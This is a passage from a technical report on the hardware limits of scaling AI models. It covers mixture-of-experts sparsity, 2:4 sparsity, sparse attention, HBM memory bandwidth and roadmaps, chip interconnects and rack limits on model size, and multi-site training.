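Hardware probably limits useful sparsity before the mathematics of sparse models does. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, also found that loss kept falling as sparsity rose to about 98%, when they counted only FLOP. But they estimated that on 512 GPUs the sparsest design would take 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one, partly because of the traffic between experts. When they instead fixed the hardware and time at 32 GPUs for five days, an intermediate sparsity gave the lowest predicted loss. Their formula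 also contains a penalty that would eventually outweigh the gains from sparsity even if communication took no time.

### How sparse today's models are

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open-weight model that uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10x |
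| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 35x |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, writing | 552 billion | 16 billion | 35x |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reading | 552 billion | 8 billion | 69x |

The DeepSeek figures leave out another 196 billion parameters in a component called Engram. All these ratios cover the whole model, including parts that run for every token, such as attention. Abnar and colleagues counted only experts, so the same model would look sparser on their measure.

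The sparsity of the leading closed models is not public. Nesov assumes about 8x for the largest models of 2026, with 1.3 trillion of their 10 trillion parameters active, inferred from the likely training computation and the hardware available to serve them. If these models are instead at 30x, their developers have already used the gain.

According to Nesov, Chinese open models are sparser because their developers have less computation for training and the systems that serve the models hold about a trillion parameters. A denser model of the same total size would be better, but it would cost more to train and run. If this is right, these models are highly sparse to save money, and their sparsity is weak evidence of what a richer laboratory would choose.

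### Why 2:4 sparsity is little used

In the 2:4 pattern, at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores only the other two, each with a 2-bit index marking its position, and uses the indexes to select the matching inputs, which halves the number of multiplications. NVIDIA has built support for this pattern into its chips since the Ampere generation of 2020 and advertises up to twice the speed.

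In practice the gain is smaller. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) measured speedups of up to 1.5x for individual multiplications, and calculated that applying the pattern to the feed-forward networks of a 405-billion-parameter model would make training about 1.2x as fast overall. Small multiplications benefit least. In tests on NVIDIA's B200 in *SpenseGPT* (2026), large ones ran up to twice as fast, but some small ones ran slower than without sparsity. This probably makes the pattern less useful in a mixture of experts, where each expert handles only a fraction of the tokens.

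Sparsity is harder to use during training because the weights keep changing. A weight that was among the two largest in its group can drop out at the next step, and this sudden change disturbs training. Madhyastha and colleagues smooth the change by shrinking every weight by the second-smallest magnitude in its group. For example, 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.7, −0.3, 0 and 0. The backward pass uses the weight table transposed, so the zeros no longer fall into the right groups. Pruning the table in that direction as well raised the loss further.

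To recover the lost quality, they finished each run with ordinary dense training, which took 30,000 of the 60,000 steps for their 1-billion-parameter model. The full method also skips zeros in the activations. They estimate that each sparse step is 2.2 times as fast as a dense one, which makes the whole run about 1.37 times as fast. They list a 1.39x speedup for a 7-billion-parameter model, but that doesn't fit the number of steps they report. With 38,000 dense steps out of 48,000, the speedup would be 1.13x, or 1.26x if the sparse steps took no time.

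Lower precision has also been a better way to get the same doubling. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) compared the two for running trained 8-billion-parameter models. Wherever a chip still offered a narrower number format, switching to it was faster and more accurate than adding 2:4 sparsity. Pruning discards information that extra precision in the remaining weights can't restore. Removing half the weights also saves less than half the memory. With 8-bit weights, the 2:4 pattern takes 5 bits per original weight, 4 for the values and 1 for their positions. In 2026 the maintainers of vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used programs for running and compressing models, removed support for 2:4 sparsity because few people used it.

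This could change as number formats stop getting narrower. Sparsity still made the main multiplications 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast when combined with the narrowest format each chip supported. But on Blackwell chips, 4-bit weights must be kept or dropped in pairs, which loses more information, and Qin's retraining did not restore usable reasoning.

### Sparse attention

With ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Sparse attention first uses a small component called an indexer to score the earlier tokens, which takes little compute. The model then runs full attention on only the highest-scoring ones.

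The version of sparse attention from the Chinese company MiniMax scores blocks of 128 tokens and keeps 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, tested it on a 109-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, and it matched the quality of full attention. With a million tokens of context, it reduced the arithmetic in attention by a factor of 28.4, and the measured speed-up was 14.2x for reading the prompt and 7.6x for generating text.

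The formulas in the same paper imply a ceiling. For a text of N tokens, the arithmetic as a share of full attention is

i + 4,096/N

where i is the indexer's share. At a million tokens the second term is 0.4%. The total is 1/28.4, or 3.5%, so i must be about 3.1%. The indexer therefore does almost nine-tenths of the remaining work. It still scans the whole text, so the saving can never exceed about 32x, however long the text is.

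Other models have the same problem. According to *AttentionIndex* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 spend 53–58% of their prompt-reading time choosing tokens when the context is a million tokens long. If that step took no time, reading would be 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. *CISA* (2026) also notes that a count of skipped comparisons can overstate the real speed-up.

Developers are now trying to reduce the computation that selection requires. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes compressing several tokens into one entry before selecting. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that 21 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash select the top 512 entries and 20 others read a version of the context compressed 128 to 1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also limits later indexers to candidates that an earlier one chose. In *Multi-layer Indexer*, Bikel (2026) runs selection at the same time as attention,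 which needs no retraining. Most of the measured gain comes from an older method, IndexCache, which removes the indexer from some layers. At 128,000 tokens, IndexCache alone made output up to 1.28 times as fast with an eighth of the indexers left, and the two methods together reached 1.32 times with a quarter left.

Pretraining on short texts gains much less from sparse attention. In a dense model with layers 8,192 numbers wide, trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, comparing tokens and combining the results takes about 11% of the arithmetic by Abnar and colleagues' FLOP formula. Removing all of it would therefore make training at most 1.13x as fast. For sequences of a million tokens, the share is 94%.

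### What remains, and how fast it could come

A developer at 8x sparsity has used about 61% of the gain available up to 30x, on a logarithmic scale. The data shortage probably reduces the remaining 2x gain to between 1.3x and 1.8x, and communication between chips could reduce it further. A gain of 1.3x to 1.8x equals about 2.5 to 6 months of growth in computation at 3.55x a year, or 9 to 21 months at 1.4x a year. Developers already at 30x would need to reach about 120x sparsity for another theoretical 2x, and the best ratio at that level would be 480 tokens per active parameter.

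2:4 sparsity could plausibly yield a 1.1x to 1.4x gain in training, but developers may never use it. Sparse attention could still make models that already use it roughly twice as fast at reading million-token prompts. A developer that still uses full attention would gain far more on long texts.

These gains will probably arrive gradually. Developers normally choose a model's sparsity before pretraining, so a change has to wait for the next large run. They can also raise sparsity in stages, and each doubling yields only about a 1.4x gain in theory. Nesov expects the largest models to stay near 8x sparsity in 2027 and reach 30x in 2028, when enough large groups of linked chips should be available to serve them. Sparse attention could spread faster, because Lai and colleagues found that they could convert a model trained with full attention to sparse attention with almost no loss of quality.

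## Memory bandwidth and capacity

A sparse model does little arithmetic for each token, but the experts it doesn't use for that token still take up memory, and chips serving many users at once have to read most of the experts. When a model generates output, how fast chips read memory usually matters more than how fast they multiply.

### Why writing is slower than reading

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once because they already exist, but it has to write its output one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) trace most of the inefficiency of today's chips to this difference. Each new token takes a pass through the whole network, and for each pass the chips have to fetch the weights again from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory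 chips beside the processor.

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a program performs for each byte it reads. Each token takes two FLOP per weight, and an 8-bit weight is one byte, so a single request with 8-bit weights has an intensity of 2. NVIDIA's H100 can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic and read 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second, or about 600 FLOP for every byte. A single request would therefore leave more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

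Operators therefore use batching: the chip reads a weight once and applies it to the next token of many requests. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives the batch size at which reading and arithmetic take equally long,

b = p · C / (2B)

where p is the number of bytes per weight, C the chip's FLOP per second and B its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. For an H100 with 8-bit weights, b is about 300 requests. A mixture of experts needs a larger batch, because each expert handles only some of the tokens. At 8x sparsity, the figure for the experts rises to about 2,400. Sparsity doesn't save much reading either. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a batch of just 32 requests uses almost 99% of the experts.

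Batching doesn't reduce the amount of stored context that chips must read for each new token, because each request has its own. At every layer, attention uses two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, which the chips keep in a KV cache to avoid recalculating them. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, which stores about 360 KB per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips have to read 36 GB of cache for every token they generate. For seven such requests, they have to read more cache than the model's 244 GB of weights. At $2 an hour for an H100, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens.

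### How often a chip can read its memory

Memory sets a simple upper limit on speed:

passes per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per pass

In the worst case, weights and caches fill the whole memory and every pass reads all of it. Adding chips to hold a bigger model doesn't change the result, since each chip reads its own memory at the same time as the others. Nesov calculated how long a full read takes on recent NVIDIA chips:

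| Chip | Capacity per stack | Bandwidth per stack | Full read | Full reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 GB | 0.8 TB/s | 20 ms | 50 |
| GB200 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 24 ms | 42 |
| GB300 | 36 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 36 ms | 28 |
| Rubin | 36 GB | 2.75 TB/s | 13 ms | 77 |

The H100 figure slightly overstates the chip's memory speed because Nesov used the top speed of the memory standard. Erdil used the lower speed of the actual product and got 24 ms. Erdil also assumes that chips sustain only about 75% of their rated bandwidth, which would lower Rubin's limit to 58 passes a second.

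GB300 has 50% more memory than GB200 but the same bandwidth. A model that fits on both chips runs at the same speed on each, while one that needs GB300's extra memory runs more slowly. Rubin has the same capacity as GB300 and almost three times the bandwidth.

### Getting more from each pass

One way past the limit is to produce several tokens per pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, the same way it processes a prompt. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then replaces that one. The acceptance rule ensures that each output has exactly the same probability as if the large model had written it alone.

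If the large model accepts each token with probability α and the draft is γ tokens long, Erdil's formula for the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, this average is about 3. Longer drafts help less and less, and the average can never exceed 5. Nesov assumes a 3x gain from multi-token prediction, a variant in which the model drafts its own tokens. That raises the limit for a full read to 125 tokens per second on GB200 and about 230 on Rubin. Drafting and checking also take time, and Erdil estimates a 2x gain for a 405-billion-parameter model at a fixed cost per token.

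Operators can also store less data for each token of context. DeepSeek-V3 caches about 60 KB per token, a sixth of what Mistral Large 2 needs. If weights and caches each fill half of a GB200's memory, shrinking the caches to a sixth of their size leaves 58% of the memory to read on each pass. That takes 14 ms and raises the limit from 42 passes a second to 71. The operator could instead serve six times as many requests at the old speed. However, DeepSeek's compression requires about four times as much arithmetic in attention, and arithmetic can become the bottleneck again with contexts of ten thousand tokens or more.

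Providers have probably already made most of these software gains. Erdil thought in 2025 that providers without speculative decoding would struggle to compete with those that had it.

### Where extra bandwidth stops helping

For short contexts, Erdil found that doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20%. An operator who wants more speed can already spread the weights over more chips, so that each one reads less. But the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer, and with more chips these exchanges take longer. At the best compromise between the two,

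time per token ∝ (exchange time)^(2/3) × (read time)^(1/3)

where the read time is for one chip reading the whole model. Doubling the bandwidth multiplies the time per token by 0.79, and it takes an eightfold increase to halve it.

Groq's chips, which use on-chip memory, have up to 80 TB/s of bandwidth, 24 times the H100's 3.3 TB/s. If speed scales with the cube root of bandwidth, they should be about 2.9 times as fast. Artificial Analysis, which measures the speed of public AI services, found in 2024 that Groq was generally two to three times as fast as the quickest service on NVIDIA chips.

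Kwon (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, quotes a Samsung executive who complains that the industry doesn't yet understand that memory bandwidth determines tokens per second. Samsung sells memory and so has an interest in this claim, which is too strong for short contexts. It is much more accurate for long contexts, where the caches account for most of the memory traffic and larger batches don't help. An operator with a fixed number of chips also gains more from bandwidth than Erdil's formula implies, because the formula assumes that more chips are available.

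### The next memory stacks

HBM has improved steadily rather than in one jump. Ma and Patterson list a maximum of 128 GB/s per stack for the first generation in 2013 and 2,048 GB/s for HBM4 in 2026, a 16-fold increase, or about 1.24x a year. Maximum capacity also grew 16-fold, so reading a full stack of the largest size still takes about 34 ms. A full read takes less time on Rubin because NVIDIA runs its memory faster than the standard requires and uses smaller stacks.

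The next version, HBM4E, follows the same pattern. SK hynix shipped samples in June 2026 that run at up to 16 gigabits per second per pin, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026). The company's figures are 48 GB and 4 TB/s per stack (Mujtaba, *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*, 2026). Reading a full stack would take 12 ms, only slightly less than on Rubin, but chips could read a model of fixed size about 1.45 times as fast as Rubin can. Mass-produced stacks may be slower than the samples, and Nesov allows for 3.6 TB/s.

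Samsung wants HBM5 to double the performance of HBM4E. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* estimates this at about 4 TB/s per stack in 2028 or 2029. But SK hynix already advertises that speed for HBM4E, which would double to 8 TB/s. Nesov guesses 5.6 TB/s, about twice Rubin's bandwidth. With the larger stacks Nesov also expects, reading a full stack would take 14 ms.

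Each step is getting harder. The vertical connections inside a stack are difficult to speed up, so manufacturers add more of them, which takes up space. Total power also keeps rising because bandwidth grows faster than energy efficiency (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory*). According to Ma and Patterson, HBM became 35% more expensive per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory got cheaper.

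### Memory on top of the processor

Chip makers could make a larger, one-time change by putting memory on top of the processor instead of beside it. Connections could then cover the whole face of the chip instead of its edges. Samsung claims that such a design, zHBM, could give an AI chip up to eight times the performance it would have with HBM5 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung introduces zHBM to stack memory vertically on logic chip*). Samsung displayed only a mockup. According to Kwon, the company was still defining the first specifications in August 2026 and expected products from 2029.

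*Samsung bets on zHBM as 2.5D memory nears its limits* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung aims to raise the whole system's speed from about 100 to 1,000 tokens per second per user. If the eightfold claim refers to bandwidth, Erdil's formula implies only a twofold gain in speed on short contexts, so most of the rest of the tenfold gain would have to come from faster links between chips. Heat is another difficulty because a stacked processor has less surface to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a lower clock speed, which slows the system little when the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory.

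They also propose stacks of flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives. A stack would hold 512 GB, over ten times as much as a 48 GB stack of HBM4, and could deliver the same 1.6 TB/s. But reading all of it would take 0.3 seconds, which limits a full stack to about three passes a second. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so it can't hold a KV cache that changes with every token. It would suit reference documents, or experts that the router rarely chooses.

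### Weights on the chip

SRAM, the memory built into the processor, is much faster than HBM but takes up far more space per bit. A Groq chip of the generation Erdil studied has about 230 MB of SRAM, so storing the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits would take over 300 chips. Cerebras makes a single processor from an entire silicon wafer, which leaves more room for SRAM and avoids much of the communication between chips. Ma and Patterson consider SRAM alone insufficient, because language models soon became too large for it and both companies had to add external memory.

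NVIDIA has since made a deal with Groq. But a model with 10 trillion parameters, the size Nesov assumes for 2026, would fill about 24,000 Groq chips of that generation even in NVFP4. SRAM is therefore more likely to supplement HBM than to replace it.

Taalas, a chip company, builds the weights of one model into the silicon of its chip, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. This is the extreme case of the bandwidth gain, though the KV cache still needs memory. A model too large for one chip would have to be split over several, and communication between them would again limit speed. New weights also require new chips, a serious drawback for developers who update their models often.

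The fastest figures come from the companies that sell the hardware:

| System | Model | Tokens per second per user | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | Llama 3 8B | 400 | Artificial Analysis, 2024 |
| NVIDIA GPUs | Llama 3 70B | 150 | Artificial Analysis, 2024 |
| Groq | Several | 2–3 times the fastest NVIDIA service | Artificial Analysis, 2024 |
| Cerebras | Llama 3.1 405B | 969 | Company's claim |
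| Samsung zHBM | Not specified | 1,000 | Target for a future product |

The Cerebras figure comes from the title of an announcement listed in Gwern's *'AI hardware' directory*. Erdil's rule of thumb gives 56 tokens per second for a dense model of that size on NVIDIA chips, roughly the speed of services in 2024, so the claimed speed is 17 times as fast. Even if the figure is accurate, it is for a model far smaller than the leading ones.

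### When speed adds capability

Faster output makes a model more capable when the work is one long chain of steps and time is short. An agent that has to write a million tokens in sequence needs 4.6 hours at 60 tokens per second and 17 minutes at 1,000. In an hour, the slower agent would get through only about a fifth of the work. More chips don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before.

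Without a deadline, a slower system still reaches the same answer, but later. When a task divides into independent parts, an operator can run many slow copies side by side. More bandwidth then matters mainly because it lowers the cost per token, though cheaper tokens also let developers afford longer reasoning. More bandwidth also lets larger models run at an acceptable speed, which may affect capability more than faster output from the same model.

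Customers seem to value speed highly. Erdil found that 2024 prices fit a model in which a token is worth eight times as much if it arrives twice as fast. This inference relies on a simplified market, but it helps explain why companies build expensive chips for fast output.

### The memory shortage

Rubin has 2.75 times the memory bandwidth of GB200. By Erdil's formula, this makes a model run about 1.4 times as fast on short contexts, and up to 2.75 times as fast when reading caches takes nearly all the time. HBM4E and HBM5 could together roughly double that bandwidth by 2029, before any gain from stacked memory. These gains don't convert directly into months of training computation, because they speed up running a model rather than pretraining one.

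Supply will determine how quickly these chips spread. The research firm IDC estimates that long-term supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027. HBM, phones and computers all use a type of memory called DRAM. An analyst cited in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) forecasts that AI will use most of the world's DRAM capacity in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

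Moving memory production to AI is a one-time gain. If AI already takes half of production, taking the rest would at most double its supply, and if it takes 69%, the most it could gain is a factor of 1.45. The practical limit is lower because phones, cars and ordinary servers will keep some of the memory. Further growth has to come from denser chips and new factories. Growth from denser chips will be slow. Ma and Patterson note that quadrupling the capacity of a DRAM chip used to take three to six years and now takes more than ten.

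Forecasters disagree about when the shortage will end. IDC expects no relief until late 2028 (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*), while TrendForce, another research firm, expects prices to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). Under either forecast, scarce memory will slow the spread of faster chips through 2027, though companies with supply contracts will get them sooner. Outsiders should be able to foresee most of the gain, because manufacturers announce new memory years before they sell it in volume. A fall in memory prices could be more abrupt. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) warns that today's investment could lead to overcapacity, in which case AI companies could buy bandwidth much faster than they can now.

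## Links between chips and between data centres

The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers have to divide them among many chips. The speed at which those chips exchange results limits the size of the models a company can serve at a useful speed. It also determines whether a training run needs one giant site or can use several.

### Four ways to divide the work

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four methods, which developers normally combine:

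| Method | What each chip or group holds | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each weight table | Partial sums, which the chips add together | In every layer |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Each token's activations, to the chosen experts and back | In every layer with experts |
| Pipeline parallelism | Several consecutive layers | Each token's activations | At each boundary between groups |
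| Data parallelism | A copy of the model | Gradients for all the weights | Once per training step |

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, because the next calculation can't start until the chips have added up their partial sums. Pipeline parallelism sends much less, but later groups sit idle until the first tokens reach them. If P groups process a batch in m portions, the idle share of the time is

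(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With 8 groups and 8 portions, chips are idle 47% of the time. With 64 portions, this falls to 10%. Newer schedules can fill almost all of the idle time with calculations that no other group needs yet.

In data parallelism, each copy of the model receives about two numbers per parameter at every step, however many tokens it has processed. Larger batches therefore reduce traffic per token, which makes this method the best suited to slow links.

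A scale-up system is a group of chips linked closely enough to work almost as one chip. NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s per Rubin GPU for links inside the rack and 0.45 TB/s for links that leave it, a ratio of nearly seven. (Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gave an earlier figure of 3.6 TB/s for the in-rack links.) NVIDIA's figures add sending and receiving together, as the chip research firm SemiAnalysis points out, so the speed in each direction is half as high. Because links are faster inside a scale-up system, developers keep tensor and expert parallelism there where they can, and use pipeline and data parallelism between systems.

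Links between sites also have a delay that no equipment can remove. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a message takes at least 5 ms to cover 1,000 km.

### The largest model a rack can serve

Nesov combined these constraints with memory read times to estimate the largest model each generation of NVIDIA hardware can serve. The estimate assumes 4-bit weights fill half of each system's memory and KV caches the other half. The model's layers are spread over a pipeline of N scale-up systems, and T is the time to read a system's whole memory once.

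To produce its next tokens, a request has to pass through all N systems. Each of them reads all its weights, which takes T/2, or NT/2 for the whole trip. A system reads only 1/N of its caches at a time, because the other requests are elsewhere in the pipeline. That takes T/2N per system, or T/2 for the trip. The total is

(N + 1) · T/2

Nesov's target is 80 tokens per second per request. If multi-token prediction yields three tokens per trip, each trip can take at most 37.5 ms, so N + 1 can be at most 75 ms divided by T.

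The relevant system for 2026 is the GB300 rack, which takes 36 ms to read its memory. Since 75/36 is 2.1, N is 1. The rack has 20 TB of memory, so 10 TB is available for weights. At half a byte per parameter, the limit is 20 trillion parameters.

The table compares this limit with the model size that Nesov thinks suits each year's training computation. These model sizes are based on 8x sparsity through 2027 and 30x in 2028.

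| Year | System | Memory | Systems in pipeline | Largest servable model | Size training calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 server | 0.64 TB | 2 | 1.3T | 1.4T |
| 2024 | H200 server | 1.1 TB | 1 | 1.1T | 4.2T |
| 2025 | GB200 rack | 14 TB | 2 | 27T | 7.2T |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 20 TB | 1 | 20T | 10T |
| 2027 | Rubin rack | 20 TB | 4 | 83T | 30T |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra in a Kyber rack | 110 TB | 4 | 442T | 240T |

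The limit changes in steps because it depends on rack designs. It grew about 25-fold in 2025, when NVIDIA's scale-up systems went from 8 GPUs to 72. It fell in 2026 because GB300's slow memory reads leave time for only one rack, and rose in 2027 because Rubin's faster reads leave time for four. The 2028 rise comes from Kyber, a new rack design for 144 GPUs.

The shortage was worst in 2024, when the model size suited to the training computation was nearly four times the largest the hardware could serve at that speed. Developers had to train smaller models or accept slow and expensive ones. Nesov guesses that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was near the 2025 size in the table but came out before enough GB200 racks existed. A model of that size, spread over five 8-GPU servers, could produce at most 44 tokens per second.

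Nesov expects that from 2028 training computation will set the limit instead. In 2027 a model at 30x sparsity would need 96 trillion parameters, slightly too many for four Rubin racks. In 2028 the 240-trillion-parameter model would fit easily in Kyber racks, and Nesov's figures for 2029 leave a wider margin, with a 650-trillion-parameter model and a limit of 1.7 quadrillion. Beyond that point, bigger scale-up systems make models faster to serve but don't make larger ones worth training. Much of the capability gain from bigger racks is therefore the same gain that sparsity provides, and adding the two in full would count it twice.

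### How firm the limits are

Several of Nesov's assumptions matter a great deal:

- The 80 tokens per second allow only for memory reads. Nesov expects about 60 in practice.
- Three tokens per trip may be optimistic. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, put the usual boost from speculative decoding at 1.5 to 2 tokens. With two tokens per trip, the GB200 limit falls from 27 trillion parameters to 14 trillion, and a GB300 rack with full memory reaches only 56 tokens per second.
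- The weights use 4 bits. Serving them in 8 bits would halve every limit.
- All the experts in a layer sit inside one scale-up system. A commenter objected that DeepSeek had served its V3 model with experts spread over 320 GPUs in 40 servers. Nesov replied that for much larger models, two exchanges per layer over slower links would probably cost too much speed.
- New systems take about a year to become plentiful after their release.
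- A Rubin memory stack delivers 2.75 TB/s. NVIDIA's current specification works out at 2.4 TB/s, which raises the read time from 13 ms to 15 ms. Four racks still meet the target, but only just.

DeepSeek's example shows that the limits are not strict, and they apply only to NVIDIA's hardware. Google's Ironwood chips come in groups of 256 or more, and the smallest group has about 50 TB of memory, enough for a 50-trillion-parameter model by the same rules. In 2026, a company with access to such chips could have served models too large for a GB300 rack.

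### Rubin, Kyber and Feynman

The 2027 step is on schedule. In November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it had shipped Rubin racks, which use the same 72-GPU Oberon design as the Blackwell generation. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought the Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. NVIDIA still plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and the next generation, Feynman, in 2028.

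The Kyber rack is in more doubt. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that it had slipped to 2028, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. Kyber replaces a mass of cables with a large circuit board, the midplane, which manufacturers can't yet make at scale. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, 龙's Chinese account of SemiAnalysis's posts, puts the midplane at 78 layers and estimates that the same job would take over 20,000 copper cables. NVIDIA had considered joining two Oberon racks back to back, but dropped the idea after cloud companies objected.

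NVIDIA disputed the report of a delay and said its roadmap was intact, but gave no details (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan doubted a delay would change the chip roadmap. The rack could be late without delaying the chips, since NVIDIA can sell Rubin Ultra chips in 2027 in the older rack.

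SemiAnalysis also reported that NVIDIA had cancelled the Rubin Ultra package with four processor dies and kept a version with two. If that halves the memory as well, Nesov's method gives much lower limits for a pipeline of four racks:

| Rubin Ultra version | Memory per rack | Largest servable model |
|---|---|---|
| Kyber, four dies (Nesov's assumption) | 110 TB | 442T |
| Kyber, two dies | 55 TB | 221T |
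| Oberon, two dies | 28 TB | 111T |

If Kyber racks arrive in 2028 and take a year to become plentiful, developers who depend on NVIDIA will be limited to models of 111 trillion parameters for most of that year. Nesov's 240-trillion-parameter model would not fit. By interpolation between Nesov's figures, the same training computation would support a model at about 12x sparsity instead of 30x. The theoretical gain over 8x sparsity would then be about 1.3x instead of 2x. To get the rest of the gain, developers would have to wait until 2029 or use other companies' chips.

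Systems larger than a Kyber rack depend on optical links between racks. Copper is cheaper, but it works only over short distances at these speeds, so NVIDIA uses it inside racks. Patel and colleagues describe two such planned systems, NVL576, made of eight Oberon racks, and NVL1152, a Feynman system made of eight Kyber racks. Ordinary plug-in optical parts made an earlier 576-GPU design too expensive. The new designs would use co-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals to light beside the switch chip. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reports that NVIDIA plans to raise bandwidth from about 130 TB/s per rack with Blackwell to over 1,000 TB/s with Feynman. SemiAnalysis expects NVL576 to be late or rare because co-packaged optics are still hard to make, so Feynman will probably be their first real test.

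### Training across sites

Nesov expects a leading training run to use about 3 GW in 2028, ten times as much as in 2026. Few places can supply that much power to one site, so spreading a run over several sites becomes attractive.

Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023. Each group of chips held the whole model, and the groups exchanged gradients over Google's own network at every step. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated fibre network joining its AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,000 km apart.

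The traffic grows with the size of the model. Nesov's 2028 model, for example, would train for three months on 420 trillion tokens (including repeats). With batches of 100 million tokens, training would take 4.2 million steps of just under two seconds each. If two sites each hold a copy and send gradients in 16 bits, each must receive 480 TB per step, or about 2,000 terabits per second. A pair of long-distance fibres carries a few tens of terabits per second, so the link would need about a hundred pairs. That would be expensive, but a company building gigawatts of data centres could afford it.

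Low-communication methods need far less bandwidth. In DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2023), each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then average the changes in their weights, update the shared model and start again from it. With eight groups of chips, the method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. At that ratio, the 2028 example would need about 4 terabits per second on average, which a single fibre pair could carry.

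A method tested on small models may not work for large ones. Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested DiLoCo on models of up to 10 billion parameters. The loss in quality from training separate copies shrank as models grew, which is encouraging, but a 2028 model would be thousands of times larger.

Public demonstrations are also small. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with chips on three continents. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/2,700 of Nesov's estimate for the leading models of 2026. Large companies have better links and could do much larger distributed training runs, but they seldom publish how they train.

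### The latency limit

More bandwidth can't speed up training indefinitely, because some of the work has to happen in order. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, and within a step the data must pass through the layers one after another, forwards and then backwards. If D is the number of training tokens, b the batch size, L the number of layers and τ the shortest possible time for one layer, then

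training time ≥ (D/b) · 2L · τ

With 200 layers, the 2028 example involves 1.7 billion layer passes in sequence. Finishing them in three months allows 4.6 ms for each. Exchanges inside a rack take microseconds, well within that limit. A message between sites 1,000 km apart takes longer than 4.6 ms, so the sites can't share the work of individual layers. They can still exchange gradients once per step, or weights every few hundred steps.

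Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated where such limits would affect a three-month run on 2024 hardware. With H100 chips and ordinary networks, chips start to lose much of their time to data movement at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Faster links between servers raise that threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. At about 10³¹ FLOP, delays make the run impossible even if the developer accepts very low efficiency. Nesov's 2028 run, at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, exceeds the lowest of these thresholds, which helps explain why developers need larger scale-up systems for training as well as for serving models. Nesov's 2031 run, at 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would have to be about 45 times larger to reach the point where training becomes impossible.

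Shorter delays help, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better hardware would allow runs at most a hundred times larger. Larger batches would also help by reducing the number of steps, but increasing a batch beyond a certain size, the critical batch size, adds little to what the model learns per step. One theory they discuss implies that this size grows only with the sixth root of training computation, so a run using a million times more computation could use batches only ten times as large.

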